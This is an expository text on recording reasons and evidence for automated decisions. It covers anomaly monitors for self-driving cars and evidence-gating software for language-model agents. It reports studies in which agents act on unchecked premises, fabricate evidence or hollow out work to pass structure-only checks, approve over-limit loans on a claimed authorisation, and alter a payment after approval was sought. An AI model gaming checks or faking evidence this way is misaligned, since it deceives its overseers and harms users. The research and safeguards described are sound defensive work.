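Rules can compare these descriptions, but translating measurements into words discards numbers that the decision may need. "Moving quickly" could describe a car at 12 m/s or at 24 m/s. With the brakes from the earlier example, the first car stops in 30 m and the second in 108 m. A record should therefore keep the measurement beside the word, along with the threshold that separates "quickly" from "slowly".

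### Checking a description against common sense

Suppose the vision system reports that a mailbox is crossing the street. The monitor matches the verb to one of a few basic physical actions from the AI researcher Roger Schank's scheme for representing meaning. "Cross" counts as moving, which requires an actor that can move by itself. The monitor then looks up "mailbox" in ConceptNet, a public network of everyday facts that links words to broader categories. A mailbox is an object, and objects can't move by themselves, so the monitor returns "unreasonable" and gives this reason. If the description adds "in a hurricane", the monitor treats the event as pushing instead of moving and returns "reasonable".

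In a record, the reason for a verdict is more useful than the verdict. For example, someone who reads that a mailbox can't move by itself can look for a person carrying it.

Gilpin tested the monitor on 100 descriptions she had written, half of them reasonable. It misjudged 18. She traced 14 of the errors to ConceptNet and 4 to the program that parses the sentences. One error was judging it reasonable for a hamburger to cross the street. ConceptNet linked "hamburger" to "food" and "food" to "animal", and animals can move. The inference was valid, but the link from "food" to "animal" was false, and anyone who can see the chain of links will quickly find that mistake.

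She also asked 100 people to rate how convincing 40 of the monitors' explanations were. The average rating was 3.94 out of 5, but this is only weak evidence that the explanations are correct, since people can find a false explanation convincing.

A second version of the monitor checks driving plans. A script extracted 221 possible rules from the Massachusetts driver's manual, and Gilpin kept 90. The monitor correctly judged all 24 test cases, which covered every combination of four traffic-light states, three movements and the presence or absence of a pedestrian. An engineer could have listed the right answers in a table, so the result is weak evidence of how the monitor would handle messier situations.

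Gaps in the monitor's common-sense knowledge are a greater problem because it returns "unreasonable" whenever no rule supports a description. A truth maintenance system would label such a description OUT, which is different from false. If the knowledge base has no entry for cargo bikes, a correct sighting of one gets the same verdict as a report of a walking mailbox. Gilpin limits the damage by treating the verdict as a reason to discount a subsystem's output rather than ignore it. A record could also distinguish "no rule supports this" from "a rule contradicts this".

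### From three verdicts to one action

In the simulated crash, the vision system keeps changing its label for the same object, while the lidar detects something large and moving. The monitors write their reasons as triples of subject, relation and value. The table shows some of the published entries, with "object 4" as a short name for the lidar's detection of the pedestrian and her bicycle.

| | Vision | Lidar | Tactics |
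|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | (monitor, judgement, unreasonable) | (monitor, judgement, reasonable) | (monitor, judgement, reasonable) |
| Reason | (all_labels, inconsistent, negRel) | (object 4, IsA, large_object) | (input_data, speed, fast) |
| Reason | (all_labels, locatedAt, consistent) | (object 4, moving, True) | (input_data, direction, forward) |
| Recommendation | (monitor, recommend, discount) | (monitor, recommend, avoid) | (monitor, recommend, proceed) |

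The only connection the vision monitor found in its knowledge base between a vehicle, a bike and an unknown object was that all three can be in the same place. The car can therefore treat the labels as doubtful and still keep the premise that something is there. The monitor's assessment of the labels is a little harsh, though, because "unknown object" means only that the classifier could not identify the object, and a change from "unknown" to "bike" as the car approaches may simply result from a better view.

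The lidar's recommendation to avoid the object conflicts with the tactics monitor's recommendation to proceed. The synthesizer settles such conflicts with a ranked list of priorities:

1. passenger safety
2. passengers' perception of safety
3. passenger comfort
4. efficiency, such as a short route.

Gilpin implemented only the first. It requires the car to keep the same speed and direction from one moment to the next and to avoid threatening objects. Gilpin, in *System-wide Monitoring for Anomaly Detection*, writes these conditions in Prolog, a programming language based on logic. For an object *x*, the definition of a threat is

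threat(*x*) ⇔ moving(*x*) ∧ near(*x*) ∧ large(*x*).

To check whether proceeding is safe, the synthesizer starts from the goal "passenger is safe" and works backwards through the rules to build a tree of conditions. Every object must be stationary, distant or small, both now and at the next moment. Object 4 is none of these, so the synthesizer adds the statement that it is a threat, and the goal fails. The synthesizer then accepts the lidar output and discounts the vision labels.

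This explains why the car shouldn't proceed, but not what it should do instead. The synthesizer's conclusion that the car should veer and slow down seems to come from two further rules for safe driving. A car at high speed shouldn't stop suddenly, and a car that slows down while gradually changing direction makes a safe turn.

Because the reasons form a tree, an engineer can query it for counterfactuals. For example, if the object had been small, one of the alternatives would have held and the car could have proceeded. The engineer can also add or remove information to see whether the conclusion changes.

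The same tree shows weaknesses in the rules. The object in the braking example is stationary, so it isn't a threat under this definition. Engineers could fix this by measuring movement relative to the car, but the record would have to specify that meaning of "moving". A small child might not count as "large". Gilpin notes that nails and potholes, which are small or don't move, can cause accidents.

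Missing data is more dangerous, because Prolog's "not" succeeds whenever the program fails to prove a statement, as if OUT meant "false". The rules therefore also need a premise that the lidar is working and has a clear view of the road.

The conclusion also follows less neatly than the explanation suggests. Read literally, the first condition for passenger safety forbids changes in the car's speed and direction, which would rule out slowing down and veering. The example makes sense only if the condition forbids just large or sudden changes, as Gilpin describes it elsewhere.

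The explanation also includes the claim that the car is going too fast to stop suddenly, but not a comparison of the stopping distance with the distance available. In the real crash, the sensors first registered the pedestrian about six seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 43 mph (19 m/s) and was therefore about 115 m away. Braking at 3 m/s² after a half-second delay would have stopped it in about 71 m, so the car didn't need to stop suddenly or veer.

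Somebody also has to defend the choice of priorities. Gilpin wrote them by hand and kept them vague to avoid ethical questions about particular obstacles. All three priorities above efficiency concern passengers, so pedestrians are protected only because the rules classify large moving objects as threats to the people in the car. A designer who considers pedestrians' safety equally important has to add it to the list, and the record should identify which version of the list the car used.

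### Testing the synthesizer on damaged data

Gilpin and her colleagues used a crash simulation to demonstrate that the reasoning could work. They ran it in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and analysed the logs afterwards. CARLA couldn't show a pedestrian pushing a bicycle, so Gilpin altered the lidar data to match the bicycle's length. She also supplied the vision system's changing labels herself. The example therefore shows what the monitors and synthesizer do with inconsistent labels, but not how well they handle a working classifier's output.

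For a numerical test, she used nuScenes, a dataset of urban driving. People had already corrected its labels, so it contained few mistakes to find. She therefore added errors to half the objects in each frame by changing either the label or the size. She kept the size changes between zero and two standard deviations, because a car more than 20 m wide would have been too easy to spot. The table gives averages from ten runs on 18,538 labelled objects.

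| Method | Correct | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| No synthesizer | 85.6% | 7.1% | 7.3% |
| Always prefer one subsystem, chosen arbitrarily | 88.9% | 7.9% | 3.2% |
| Synthesizer with the safety priority | 93.5% | 4.8% | 1.7% |

The safety priority improved accuracy by 7.9 percentage points. An arbitrary preference for one subsystem improved it by 3.3 points, so it is fairer to compare the safety rules with that preference (the middle row). The safety rules still made fewer errors of both kinds.

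Injected errors are useful for this comparison because the experimenter knows exactly which objects are wrong and can test every method on the same kind of error. However, the accuracy depends heavily on the errors chosen. Some of the size changes were close to zero, so a monitor could hardly have found them, and Gilpin notes that both error rates approach zero when the changes are much larger.

The share of damaged objects matters too. Each row of the table adds up to 100%, so the last two columns are shares of all objects, damaged and undamaged. With half the objects damaged, the synthesizer missed 1.7/50 = 3.4% of the errors and raised false alarms for 4.8/50 = 9.6% of the sound objects. If a classifier were wrong about only 1 object in 100, the same rates would give

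(0.99 × 0.096)/(0.01 × 0.966) ≈ 9.8

false alarms for every error found. A car that slowed down at each one would be unpleasant to ride in and might be hit from behind.

Random damage also differs from the way sensors and classifiers fail. Heavy rain can affect the camera and the lidar together for several minutes, but Gilpin damaged objects one at a time, in single frames. She left out errors that last several frames because creating them requires carefully tracking objects. The changing labels in the crash simulation are an error of this kind, so the numerical test did not cover the failure that motivated the design. She considered testing the architecture on the mistakes of leading nuScenes algorithms, but most of those algorithms weren't open source.

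One of the published outputs shows why a label and a detection should be separate premises. Gilpin changed a pedestrian's label to "traffic cone", and the monitor correctly flagged the object as too tall to be one. The explanation ended with "Ignoring objects detected to the right", which was where the pedestrian stood. The object's height justified rejecting the label, but the lidar data and the bounding box still showed that something was there.

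### Whose reasons the record contains

"Too tall for a traffic cone" is a reason to doubt the classifier's label, but it doesn't explain why the classifier assigned that label, because the monitor has access only to the classifier's output. A record that presented the monitor's reasons as the classifier's would be a post-hoc explanation. The braking car's record can avoid this by stating the source of each premise.

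| Premise | Source | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Something stands 40 m ahead | Lidar | Stored returns from that distance |
| It is a pedestrian | Camera classifier | Label and score; the classifier's reasons are unknown |
| The label fits the object's size | Monitor | Height of 1.7 m; size rule, version 3 |
| It isn't moving | Lidar tracking program | Positions in the last five readings |

If the size rule is wrong, the third premise loses its support, but the first remains and the car still has a reason to brake.

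A language model can replace the hand-built knowledge base and fill some of its gaps. *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (2023) has a model judge whether each object a car has detected is normal or could cause unsafe behaviour. In one example, the model flags a green balloon because the car might mistake it for a green traffic light. Few engineers would have thought to write that rule. But the reasons still come from the monitor, and they are harder to audit than ConceptNet's, where a reader can find and correct the link from "food" to "animal".

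Some recent driving models write out their reasoning before choosing a path. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) tests monitors that check whether this reasoning matches the planned path. The best monitor reached an F1 score of 0.82, a measure that penalises both false alarms and missed inconsistencies. It used the language model Claude Opus 5.5 as a judge and gave it the car's position relative to its lane. The same judge scored only 0.61 when given raw coordinates, partly because monitors without lane information confused bends in the road with sideways manoeuvres. The choice of symbols can therefore matter as much as the program that reasons about them. A match between reasoning and path does not show that the reasoning produced the path.

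### Keeping the classifier's uncertainty

A monitor that returns only "reasonable" or "unreasonable" gives the same verdict to a slightly tall traffic cone and to one as tall as a house. Gilpin considers this a limitation and suggests scoring reasonableness instead. *Accountability Layers* (Gilpin, 2023), a later outline of her research, proposes adding a separate layer of information about the level of confidence in an explanation.

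The classifier's score seems an obvious place to start, but a single probability can hide how much evidence lies behind it. Kimbrell, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Autonomous Driving Object Detection Misclassifications with Automated Commonsense Reasoning*, use a network that outputs an amount of evidence α for each class. The probability of a class is its share of the total, and the uncertainty due to unfamiliar input is

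*u* = *C*/Σα,

where *C* is the number of classes. Suppose a network has to decide whether a traffic light is red. With evidence of 18 for "red" and 2 for "not red", the probability of red is 18/20 = 0.9 and *u* = 2/20 = 0.1. With evidence of 1.8 and 0.2, the probability is still 0.9, but *u* = 2/2 = 1. A record that stored only "red, 90%" would treat a familiar scene and a strange one alike.

Kimbrell and colleagues compare running their commonsense rules all the time with running them only on frames where the network is uncertain. One rule infers a red light if the vehicle in front has stopped at the junction. Another infers an undetected obstacle if several cars ahead steer away from the same part of a lane. These conclusions are default assumptions, since a car may also stop because it has broken down, and the record should mark them as defaults.

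In the CARLA simulator, the rules corrected some of the network's mistakes about traffic lights and obstacles. However, the method assumes that the group behaviour it detects is real, and it also detects that behaviour using neural networks that read the car's cameras. If mud covers the cameras, the system may misidentify both the light and the behaviour of the other cars, so the rules don't always provide independent evidence.

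Rules like these also cover only some situations. *Commonsense Reasoning-Aided Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (2025) reports perfect scores for its traffic-light rules in one simulated town, but those scores include only the frames to which the rules apply. The rules don't apply on an empty road, for example, because there are no other cars to learn from. The combined system still performed considerably better than the neural network alone on the whole dataset.

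### Traffic rules in readable logic

Commonsense rules help a car decide what is on the road, but the car also needs premises about what it may do there. In *Mind the Gaps*, Sartor, Wyner and Contissa (2025) encode the junction rules from the UK's Highway Code in Logical English, a restricted form of English that a program can translate into Prolog. People and vehicles can then use the same text. When a vehicle queries whether it may enter a junction, the system can return the answer in English with the steps that led to it. A record could include those steps unchanged as the support for a permission.

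The system also separates possible offences from punishable ones. A roadside monitor, which detects only the light and the vehicle's movement, reports a potential violation if the light is red and "it is not the case that the vehicle is stopped". A second program, the validator, then checks whether the vehicle had permission. A car that drives through the red light commits a punishable violation, but an ambulance can have permission to do so, in which case the validator classes its violation as mitigated. The monitor records the same entry for both vehicles, and the validator distinguishes them by adding the type of vehicle as a premise.

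Here too, "not" depends on complete information. If the record omits that the vehicle is an ambulance, the validator can't establish that it has permission and may class a lawful action as punishable.

Sartor and colleagues tested the rules in a simple simulation with two junctions, assuming that the sensor readings were correct. If a classifier mistakes a red light for a green one, the rules can produce a readable argument for driving through it. The record therefore needs to state the colour of the light as a separate premise, with the camera image as evidence. Some of the Code's instructions are also hard to encode. A program can check whether a car has stopped behind a line, but "take extra care" leaves the driver to decide how much care to take.

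Writing the rules takes expert time, and language models can do only part of the work. In *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 translate 20 rules about solid white lines, drawn from German court decisions, into Prolog. It got 12 right from ordinary English and 11 from a loose version of Logical English, so the controlled wording didn't help. A more structured prompt raised the number to 15. Newer models may do better, but with a quarter of the rules wrong, an expert would have to check them all.

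The structured prompt makes the model list a rule's assumptions before writing any code, and these are worth listing in a record too. For a ban on overtaking in the oncoming lane, the assumptions include that the solid line separates traffic going in opposite directions. A solid line on a one-way street can separate lanes going the same way, so a car that stores the assumption as a premise can determine that the ban doesn't apply there.

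## Having a language-model agent record its evidence before it acts

A language-model agent reads most of its evidence as text, such as search results, database entries and test reports. It usually writes a chain of thought as well, but a separate record of reasons can still be useful because the chain of thought may include claims the agent hasn't checked. Suppose a customer complains that a shop has charged her twice, and the agent is allowed to issue refunds. It looks up charge C1 and reads the amount of $49.99. Without looking up C2, it writes: "The shop charged her $49.99 twice. C2 is the duplicate and qualifies for a refund, so I'll refund C2." It then refunds C2.

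The refund may well be correct, but the text, like any chain of thought, doesn't separate its claims or link them to evidence, so a reader can easily miss that the agent looked up only C1. No program checks the claims against the tool log before the refund is issued. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar case to distinguish an action that turns out to be right from one that the agent had grounds for when it acted. An amount read from C1 is not evidence about C2, even if the two amounts are the same.

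### From a proposed action to a stored record

Ordinary software can sit between the agent and its tools and require the missing links:

1. The agent proposes an action, including the tool, the target and every argument. "Refund $49.99 on charge C2" is specific enough, but "refund the customer" isn't.
2. The software lists the premises that this action requires.
3. It matches each premise to an observation about the same target. Observations are tool results and answers from the user, which the software has already stored under step numbers.
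4. If a premise has no match, the software holds the action and tells the agent what is missing. The agent can look it up, ask the user or propose something else.
5. Once every premise has a match, the software stores the record and then releases the action.

The first attempt at the refund would fail the third step.

| Premise | Observation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| C2 belongs to this customer | Step 1: her account lists C1 and C2 | Supported |
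| C2 duplicates C1 | None | Missing |
| The amount of C2 is $49.99 | Step 2: the amount of C1 is $49.99 | Missing, because step 2 describes a different charge |
| The shop's rules allow a refund of C2 | None | Missing |

The agent then opens C2, compares the two charges, checks the refund rules and proposes the refund again. This time it can cite a step for every premise in its record.

The agent shouldn't write the observations itself. *Semantic Context Handoff with On-Demand Evidence for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) describes a design in which a controller stores each executed action with its result and never stores the model's reasoning as evidence. A reference to step 4 therefore leads to what the tool returned, not to the model's summary of it. The controller can remove an old result from the model's context to save space, but it keeps the result in an archive.

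Fixing the required premises before the agent starts checking also helps, because the agent then can't lower the standard to fit what it has found. In *PRIME*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) list in advance the alternative combinations of evidence that would justify each conclusion, much like de Kleer's assumption sets. A separate program refuses any conclusion that the results don't justify and points the agent to checks that might still succeed. On 480 tasks based on public records, an agent using PRIME reported no unjustified conclusions, which follows from the design as long as the requirements are correct and the checks are exact. The more informative result is that an agent that was only shown the requirements reported unjustified conclusions 26.7% of the time.

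### When an agent may act

The procedure needs a rule for deciding when a premise has enough support. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) derive one from presupposition theory, the part of linguistics that studies what speakers take for granted. A user who asks an agent to cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva takes for granted that exactly one reservation matches. If two reservations match, the agent may cancel the wrong person's flight.

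Let Π(*u*) be the set of claims that an instruction *u* relies on, and let *S* be the set of possible states of the world. Here, each state is a possible set of reservations. The agent's evidence σ is the set of states in *S* that could have produced the agent's observations. A claim φ is the set of states in which it is true. The evidence shows φ to be true if σ ⊆ φ, and false if σ and φ have no state in common. Otherwise φ is open.

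Suppose the airline has either one matching reservation (state *s*₁) or two (state *s*₂). The claim that exactly one fits is φ = {*s*₁}.

| What the search returns | σ | The claim is |
|---|---|---|
| A list of every match, with one entry | {*s*₁} | True |
| The first match only | {*s*₁, *s*₂} | Open |
| The first match and a total of 2 | {*s*₂} | False |
| A list of every match, with two entries | {*s*₂} | False |

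An action *a* is permissible if every claim φ in Π(*u*) meets at least one of these conditions before the user loses the chance to object:

σ ⊆ φ, or φ ∈ *Q*ₐ ∩ *V*ₐ, or φ ∈ *D*ₐ.

*Q*ₐ contains the claims that the agent has put to the user as open questions. *V*ₐ contains those that the user has resolved in favour of the action or has authorised the agent to act on anyway. *D*ₐ contains the claims that the agent has disclosed to the user while the action can still be undone. For example, the agent may cancel a reservation if a full list shows only one. If there are two, it can ask which one the user means and cancel that one, or cancel one and tell the user about the other while the cancelled reservation can still be restored.

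A record can store this test by listing each claim in Π(*u*) with the condition it met and the step at which it met it. The record should also include the premise that the search returns every match, with the tool's documentation as evidence. If an agent wrongly believes that a first-match search returns every match, it will treat the claim as true when it is still open.

With some tools, an agent can't meet the standard without asking a question. If nothing the agent can read differs between one matching reservation and two, then any agent, however capable, is equally likely to act before its first question in both cases. A cautious prompt can lower that probability without helping the agent tell the cases apart. If the cases look slightly different, the probabilities of acting can differ by at most the total-variation distance between the distributions of what the agent would see in each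 case. This distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap.

### What agents do about a second record

Zhao and colleagues tested 36 agents on 16 tasks like the cancellation and varied what the search returned. They also tested three of the newest models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, under selected conditions. The table shows how often the agents took an irreversible action.

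| Matching records | What the search returned | 36 earlier agents | Newest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | That record | 80% | 96–100% |
| Two | The first | 79% | 93–100% |
| Two | The first, with a note that others may match | 79% | 3–14% |
| Two | The first, with a total of 2 | 54% | 0% |
| Two | Both | 20% | 0% |

Most of the earlier agents could report the total when asked about it separately, so they often acted on a premise that their own evidence contradicted. A program that compared "exactly one fits" with a total of 2 would have held the action. The newest models opened the second record whenever a total indicated that it existed. Without that total, they acted almost as often as they did when there was only one record. Writing down their reasons wouldn't have helped in those cases unless they also questioned the search results.

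The same problem occurred in a retail benchmark after Zhao and colleagues added a second customer with the same name and zip code. When the search returned the wrong customer first, thirteen earlier agents changed the wrong account in 23% of conversations, and two of the newest models did so in about a fifth. An agent could truthfully have recorded "name and zip code match" as its evidence. The search was then redesigned to withhold every account until the user's street matched one of them, which made this error impossible if the user was truthful and knew the street. The agents then completed 66.5% of the tasks, compared with 66.0% when only one customer had that name and zip code.

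Stating a premise can lead an agent to check it. In one task from another set, the user asks the agent to delete a folder that contains one item, and the tool's result includes the number of items. Averaged over tasks of this kind, 27 agents went ahead 67% of the time when the user said nothing about the contents and 28% when the user said there were none. But adding "There is only one flight reservation for Sophia Silva" to the cancellation request, and similar sentences to related tasks, raised the rate at which 18 agents went ahead from 65% to 78%, even though the search returned two reservations. Stating a premise doesn't ensure that the agent checks it, so the software has to compare the premise with the tool's result.

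### Holding an action while evidence is missing

Coding agents often edit a function without looking at the other functions that call it. *Preventing Premature Commitment in Coding Agents with an Evidence-Conditioned Execution Layer* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents ECLoop, a program that checks for this before each edit and before the agent submits its solution. The agent can read files, search and run diagnostic commands at any time.

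ECLoop begins by having a language model read the bug report and the structure of the code, then list what the agent should examine. It converts each item into a condition

φᵢ = ⟨*b*ᵢ, *v*ᵢ, *R*ᵢ, satᵢ⟩,

where *b*ᵢ is the type of action that needs the evidence, *v*ᵢ is the part of the code concerned and *R*ᵢ is the event that has to appear in the agent's history. The function satᵢ equals 1 if the event has occurred and 0 if it hasn't. Ordinary code computes it from the commands the agent ran and their output, so the agent can't satisfy a condition by claiming to have checked something.

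For an action *a* proposed at step *t*, the missing evidence is

*U*ₜ(*a*) = {φᵢ in *C*ₜ that apply to *a* and have satᵢ(*Z*ₜ) = 0}.

Here *C*ₜ is the list of conditions and *Z*ₜ is the evidence gathered so far. Suppose the agent proposes to edit a function that calculates prices, and the checkout and invoice functions both call it. ECLoop can identify the relevant callers only after the agent names the function to be edited, using a map of the calls between functions. If the agent has read only the price and checkout functions, *U*ₜ(*a*) contains one condition, "inspect the invoice function", and ECLoop holds the edit.

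ECLoop holds an action on the same target up to three times. Without a limit, one badly chosen condition could stop the agent from ever finishing. After the third hold, ECLoop lets the action through and records the unmet conditions. Xu and colleagues call this an audited fallback. A reader can then distinguish an edit that met its conditions from one released because it reached the limit.

Xu and colleagues tested ECLoop on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues with hidden tests, using two models and two agent programs.

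| Model and agent program | Solved without ECLoop | Solved with ECLoop | Change in tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, mini-swe-agent | 56.2% | 68.0% | −12.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.5, mini-swe-agent | 75.8% | 80.6% | −6.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, Codex CLI | 40.4% | 50.8% | −5.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.5, Codex CLI | 74.8% | 79.8% | −1.4% |

With GPT-5-mini in mini-swe-agent, ECLoop solved 68 issues that the agent alone had failed to solve, but failed on 9 that the agent alone had solved. Xu and colleagues attribute those 9 failures to the fallback, which eventually released poorly supported edits. GPT-5-mini's score fell to 54.8% when it was made to review and revise its finished solution.

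They also tested ECLoop on a sample of 100 issues, removing parts of it in turn. The complete program solved 68. It solved 58 when it could not hold actions, and also 58 when it gave the agent an ordinary written summary instead of separate conditions. One sample of this size gives only a rough estimate of each part's contribution, but both results favour structured conditions that software can enforce.

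ECLoop can establish that the agent opened the invoice function, but not that the agent understood it.

### Having the model audit its own reasoning

Not every premise corresponds to a command in the log. An agent that answers questions from documents also makes inferences, and a program can't easily tell whether a sentence follows from a source. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Verify Before You Commit*, have the model do this check itself before it acts or saves a conclusion to memory. Their method, SAVER, scores how well each reasoning step is supported by the question, the earlier steps and the available evidence. The unsupported share of a chain with *L* steps is

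*U* = (number of steps that score below 0.5) / *L*.

SAVER has the model write four lines of reasoning in different styles, such as evidence first or assumptions first, and selects two that differ in structure. An auditor, which is the same model with different instructions, looks for six faults: missing assumptions, unmet preconditions, unjustified inferences, circular reasoning, contradictions and overgeneralisations. The model repairs only the faulty steps and audits the result again, for up to ten rounds. In one case, the model guessed that an arena seated 3,700 because similar arenas hold 3,500 to 4,000. The auditor flagged the guess, and the model replaced it with a figure from a source it could cite.

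On HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require facts from several documents, Llama-3.1-8B's ordinary chains of thought contained an average of 1.98 faults, and 25% of the chains had none. With SAVER, the average fell to 0.37, and 81% had none. But the same auditing procedure guided the repairs and counted the faults, so both counts would miss any fault the model couldn't recognise. When Yuan and colleagues left out the repairs, the average rose to 1.56, but the share of correct answers hardly changed (44.0% without repairs, 43.7% with them). Self-auditing seems to improve the support for an answer more than its accuracy. Yuan and colleagues call a poorly supported step "unfaithful", but a well-supported step may still have played no part in producing the answer.

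### Acting on enough evidence, and declining properly

Lin and colleagues built SafeActBench, a benchmark of 656 invented cases, to find where agents go wrong between looking something up and acting on it. The cases come from six areas, including customer service, healthcare and smart homes. Each case has a hidden list *R*(*a*) of the facts that an action *a* requires. An Evidence Ledger links every fact the agent establishes to the tool call it came from and the person or object it describes. An action is supported if the agent establishes every fact in *R*(*a*) before taking it.

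In some cases the agent should also take no action, but it fails if it refuses at once. It first has to complete the relevant checks and find the condition that rules the action out. Lin and colleagues tested five models, each in two agent programs.

| Task | Cases | Range of success rates |
|---|---|---|
| Judge whether to allow, block or defer a described action | 86 | 77.9–97.7% |
| Investigate, then take no action | 175 | 34.3–72.6% |
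| Investigate, then take one action | 131 | 31.3–61.1% |
| Take several actions in a fixed sequence | 132 | 12.1–65.2% |
| Take several actions with branching dependencies | 132 | 34.1–65.9% |

GLM-5.2 in the ZCode program judged 97.7% of the described actions correctly but completed only 12.1% of the fixed sequences. So an agent can identify which actions are acceptable and still fail to gather the evidence for its own actions.

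In the single-action cases, 37–67% of the runs that attempted an action attempted it too early. Once agents had the required evidence, nine of the ten combinations acted correctly at least 93% of the time. Software that held an action until the required evidence was complete would therefore address the most common error. It wouldn't help in cases where agents should have investigated and then declined, because 22–63% of those runs stopped before finishing the investigation and offered no action to hold. A decision to decline needs its own record, including the checks the agent made and the condition that failed.

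Lin and colleagues then made one decisive piece of evidence unavailable in 43 cases. Three agents still acted in 47–54% of the runs they completed. Warning them that missing evidence doesn't imply safety had no clear effect. But when the person making the request claimed to have checked the missing record, the agents acted in only 6, 10 and 6 of the 43 cases. This resembles the folder result, where a stated claim also drew the agent's attention to whether it was true.

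SafeActBench measures whether evidence was available before the action, but Lin and colleagues say it can't determine whether the model relied on that evidence.

### Making the record durable first

An agent's log is of little use if the program crashes after making a payment but before recording why. In *Janus*, Arslan (2026) presents a system that, before releasing an action, saves the proposed action, any approval and the decision to permit it in durable storage, where they should survive a crash. Separate checks called gates decide whether to permit the action, using only the log's contents.

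How strongly Janus enforces this order depends on how the agent connects to its tools. If the agent uses the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for tool connections, Janus can hold back the tool call itself. If a developer builds Janus into the agent's own program, that program carries out the action after Janus gives permission, but it could also act after a refusal.

Janus protects the log with a hash chain. A hash function turns any piece of data into a short code of fixed length. Changing one character of the data produces a different code, and nobody has a practical way to construct other data with the same code. The code for record *n* is

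*h*(*n*) = *H*(*h*(*n* − 1), *H*(contents of record *n*), header of record *n*),

where *H* is the hash function and the header holds details such as the time. Because each code depends on the one before, it depends on the whole history.

Suppose record 7 proposes a payment of 100 euros, record 8 contains the approval and record 9 the payment. If someone later changes 100 to 1,000 in record 7, *h*(7), *h*(8) and *h*(9) no longer match. The forger could recalculate all three codes and any later ones, so Janus also signs the log in batches with a private key. An auditor with the matching public key can detect any change made by someone without the private key. Whoever holds the private key can still write a consistent false history, so it helps if auditors keep their own copies of recent codes elsewhere.

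On a laptop, Janus added a median of 5.39 ms to an action when it handled one action at a time with an empty log. With eight at a time and 2,000 earlier tasks in the log, the median was 13.46 ms. It reached about 23–27 ms with 64 at a time and 65.9 ms with 256. The gates took only 0.01–0.02 ms, and reading the log took most of the rest. A language model takes far longer to write its answer, so few users would notice the delay. At 12 m/s, the braking car would travel about 6 cm in 5.39 ms and 79 cm in 65.9 ms. Arslan warns, however, that the laptop's virtual disk may have reported some data as stored before it was, so the real delay may be longer.

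Arslan also killed the program that writes the log 81,033 times over 72 hours, and it recovered each time without damaging the log.

In another test, a language model processed fifty invented loan applications under a limit of 5,000 euros. When the model's prompt included the limit, it declined every application that exceeded it, and Janus made no difference. When only Janus's rules included the limit, the model approved six loans that exceeded it, including one whose application said that a branch manager had already approved it. An agent without Janus paid all six loans, and one with Janus paid none. As Arslan points out, a three-line check in the ordinary agent would have stopped the same payments. Janus adds a signed record of the amount, the model's reasons and the grounds for refusal, which an auditor can check without running the model again.

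### Tying the record to the action that runs

While preparing these tests, Arslan found that Janus could apply an approval to the wrong payment. After Janus asked a person to approve a payment of 100, the agent could change the amount to 1,000,000 before the person answered. Janus then counted the approval for the new amount, because it linked approvals to the attempt rather than to the details of the proposal. Every entry in the log was well formed, and an audit that checked each decision separately found nothing wrong. Arslan changed Janus to lock the proposal when it asks for approval, then had to close five ways around the correction.

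An action's meaning can also change without anyone editing the proposal. If an agent plans to replace lines 40–52 of a file and another edit adds a line at the top, the instruction will replace the wrong lines. Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, tested this kind of shift on 640 edits and found that instructions based on line numbers corrupted the file without producing an error in 99.1% of trials. Instructions that quoted the exact text to replace never corrupted it silently. When the text had moved or changed, they either matched it or failed visibly. A record should therefore identify the target by its contents or version, and the software should check again that the target matches the record just before the action runs.

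### Irrelevant evidence, missing premises and empty forms

An agent may cite a real observation that doesn't support its premise, as when it uses C1's amount for C2. Software can catch this error by comparing identifiers, but it has more trouble when the agent cites the wrong paragraph of the right document. Canale (2026) notes in *The Last Human Gate* that a required format can exclude badly formed records without proving that the decision is correct. One practical test is to ask which results of a lookup would have counted against the premise. If none would have, the lookup was not evidence for it.

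Nobody can check a premise missing from the list. ECLoop derives its conditions from the bug report, so a vague report produces a weak list, and it drops any condition it can't connect to a specific part of the code. It also uses the same model to write the conditions and to do the work, so the model may overlook the same thing in both steps. Xu and colleagues suggest using a different or stronger model to write the conditions. For common actions such as refunds, a designer can write the list by hand and extend it after each mistake.

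An agent under pressure to finish may fill in the form without doing the work. *Bounded Loops* (2026) reports 14 instances of "hollowing", in which work that had lost its content but kept the required structure passed a structure-only check. *Nidus* (2026) reports that software-engineering agents trying to work quickly may fabricate evidence. Its remedy is to have the server compute a hash of the test files, which the agent never handles. The evidence then identifies the tests that ran, though a person still has to judge whether those tests were any good.

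The check also has to treat a missing record as a failure. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) places the check outside the agent and blocks the release of software if the evidence is missing, has an invalid signature or cites a log that doesn't match. It warns that GitHub, a site where developers store and review code, treats a skipped check as passed, so an agent that produced no record could get its software released more easily than one that produced a bad record.

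### What the delay costs

Simple checks are fast. Althoubi's program for checking shell commands (typed instructions to a computer) took a median of 2.55 ms and caught 95.8% of invalid commands. But it flagged 10% of valid ones, mostly because it couldn't find every option in the tools' help pages. Leaving one ambiguous type of option unchecked reduced this to 7%, and the program missed no more errors than before. An agent can usually recover from a false alarm, though it has to make another attempt each time.

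Checks that call a language model take longer, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that SAVER's repeated audits add considerable overhead when the reasoning is short. But extra checking can also reduce total token use, as ECLoop did by steering agents away from unproductive edits. A sensible arrangement is to let the agent read and search freely, run quick checks on every change, and reserve slow audits or human approval for actions that would be hard to undo.

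Evidence can also go out of date while the agent waits for approval. If a person takes an hour to approve the refund, another employee may have paid it by then. The software should repeat any check whose result could have changed and use the stored links to withdraw any premise that no longer holds.

### Complete and unaltered records can still be false

In *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes*, Brömme (2026) distinguishes what common protections establish from what people may assume they establish. The paper includes no experiment, but the distinctions follow from how the protections work.

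| Protection | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | The stored record matches the one that somebody hashed | Whether its contents are true |
| Signature | A particular key signed the record | Whether the signer was honest or had authority |
| Copy of the hash with an outside service | The hash existed by a certain time | When the event itself happened |
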